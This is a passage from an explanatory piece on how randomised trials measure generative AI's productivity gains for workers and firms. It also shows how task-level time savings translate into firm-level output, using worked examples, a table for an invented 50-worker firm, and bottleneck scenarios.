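If executives in the four-country survey also reported small changes as no change, the missed gains could add up. A gain of 0.5% at each of the 89% of firms that reported no effect would add 0.4% to the average, more than a quarter of the gain the executives expect over the next three years.

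### What chance adds

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who gets AI, so any differences between the two groups beforehand are due to luck, not selection. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of such trials, separates laboratory experiments, in which recruited participants do set tasks, from field experiments in real workplaces. Laboratory experiments allow tighter control over conditions but are less like ordinary work. Most trials measure how long a task takes, how independent judges rate the quality of the result, or both.

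Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which 453 university-educated professionals did writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases and short reports. A randomly chosen half had access to ChatGPT. They took 40% less time than the others, and judges rated their work 18% better. But the tasks were short and self-contained, and participants did not have to deal with clients or colleagues.

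*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three field experiments on 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and another large company. In each, a random group got access to an AI tool that suggests code. Many developers with access did not use the tool, so the researchers treated access as an instrument, like the vouchers. Using the tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

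Both trials measure what individual workers complete. Trials that measure sales or profits, such as *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, are closer to the productivity figures in firm data.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomised field experiments in which a large cross-border online retailer, with millions of users and products, added generative AI to several of its workflows. Sales rose in most of them, by up to 16.3%, but in some the effect was too small to detect. The gain depended on how much AI added to what the retailer was already doing. Across the four applications that raised sales, the gain was worth about $5 per consumer a year. Customers did not return more products or give lower ratings.

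The 16.3% sales increase applies to one workflow, not the whole company. If that workflow handled 5% of the retailer's sales, total sales would rise by 0.8%, as would turnover per worker if the number of employees stayed the same. Some of the extra sales may have come from competitors.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, forthcoming in *Management Science*, comes closest to a trial across firms. The researchers gave a random group of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, through WhatsApp. They found no detectable average effect on the businesses' revenue and profits. Owners who had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with the adviser, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

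A comparison of averages could easily miss a result like this. The adviser widened the gap between the strongest and weakest businesses, so users would do better than non-users at the 90th percentile and worse at the 10th. This result also differs from a common finding in trials on single tasks, where less skilled workers gain most. Deciding which advice to follow takes more judgement than editing a draft, which may be why the stronger owners gained.

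The estimate of no average effect is also imprecise. If log revenue had a standard deviation of 0.5 after adjusting for earlier performance, a trial with 320 businesses in each group would have a margin of error of about 8%, so it could not distinguish a 4% gain from no gain.

Researchers also randomise only who gets AI within a trial, not which companies take part. Companies that let researchers test their software are probably better organised than most. Workers without the tool may pick up methods from colleagues who have it, which would make the measured effect too small. Most of these trials used AI tools from 2022 to 2024.

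### From a faster task to a more productive firm

*Adoption of AI by Firms* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2025), a review of both kinds of study, reports large gains from experiments on single tasks. Executives can see almost no gain even when AI brings gains of 20% to 40% on a task, because it speeds up only some of a firm's tasks.

The first step is a multiplication:

share of labour time freed = share of working hours spent on the task × time saved on the task

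If a firm's employees spend 10% of their working hours on writing and AI cuts the time it takes by 20%, the firm frees 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of all its labour time. The 10% could come from 30% of the staff each spending a third of their time on writing. At British adopters in 2025, an average of 30% of staff used AI. Similarly, if software developers are a tenth of a company's workforce and each completes 26% more tasks, the company gains the equivalent of 2.6% more staff.

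Yotzov and colleagues found that the executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI saved them the same share of time on a task as it saved Noy and Zhang's writers, that work would have taken 2.5 hours without it. They would have saved one hour, or 2.5% of a 40-hour week.

Economists use the same multiplication to forecast AI's effect on whole economies. Acemoglu (2025) assumed that over ten years AI would affect tasks worth 4.6% of US output and cut their costs by an average of 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives 0.66%, his upper estimate of the gain in total factor productivity over the decade. Aghion and Bunel (2024) used a similar framework and estimated gains of between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year. The results depend far more on the inputs than on the formula, and tools that carry out longer jobs without supervision would raise those inputs. In early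 2025, only 7% of British AI users had such tools.

Freed time does not count as output, so its effect on productivity depends on how the firm uses it. The invented firm with 50 workers and £4m of value added produces £80,000 per worker. Freeing 2% of its labour time is equivalent to adding one worker. The last column of the table assumes that the firm also pays £15,000 a year for AI subscriptions.

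| What the firm does with the time | Value added per worker | After paying for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lets staff work at an easier pace or polish their work | £80,000 (no change) | £79,700 (−0.4%) |
| Employs one fewer person | £81,600 (+2.0%) | £81,300 (+1.7%) |
| Produces and sells 2% more | £81,600 (+2.0%) | £81,300 (+1.6%) |

In the first row, the staff may be happier and the documents better, but productivity in the firm's accounts falls slightly. One transport firm in the DSIT interviews described AI as "more a time-saving thing and an image thing". In the second row, someone has to leave, and it is hard to cut one job when the time saved is spread in small amounts across 50 people. In the third, customers have to want more, and if the firm has to cut its prices to attract them, it keeps less of the gain.

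Multiplying a task's share of working hours by the proportion of time AI saves on it can overstate or understate the gain in output when there are bottlenecks. Suppose an insurer spends 10% of its working hours drafting decisions on claims, and AI cuts the drafting time by 20%, saving 2% of all hours. If its clerks could already draft 110 decisions a day but its managers can approve only 100, AI raises the clerks' capacity to 137, and the insurer still issues 100. If the clerks could draft only 90 a day before, AI raises their capacity to 112 and the insurer issues 100, an increase of 11%, because drafting had been limiting its output.

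AI can also create new work that offsets some of the time saved. In the DSIT survey, 84% of users said that people checked or added to AI's output, and 67% described this human input as significant. A trial that times only the drafting leaves out any checking that happens later or in another department. If drafting a report takes a clerk five hours without AI and four with it, but a manager then spends an extra half hour looking for errors, the firm saves 10% of the time instead of 20%. If this kind of drafting makes up 10% of the firm's hours, that frees 1% of its labour time. The percentage saving in labour cost is usually smaller, because managers are paid more than clerks.

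Trials also compare people with and without AI while the rest of the firm stays the same. A firm that redesigned its work around AI might gain much more than the trial found, though it could lose output during the change, as in the early part of the productivity J-curve. For example, the insurer could train some clerks to approve simple claims and then issue all 137 decisions. A trial that gave AI to half of the clerks would not have measured that gain.
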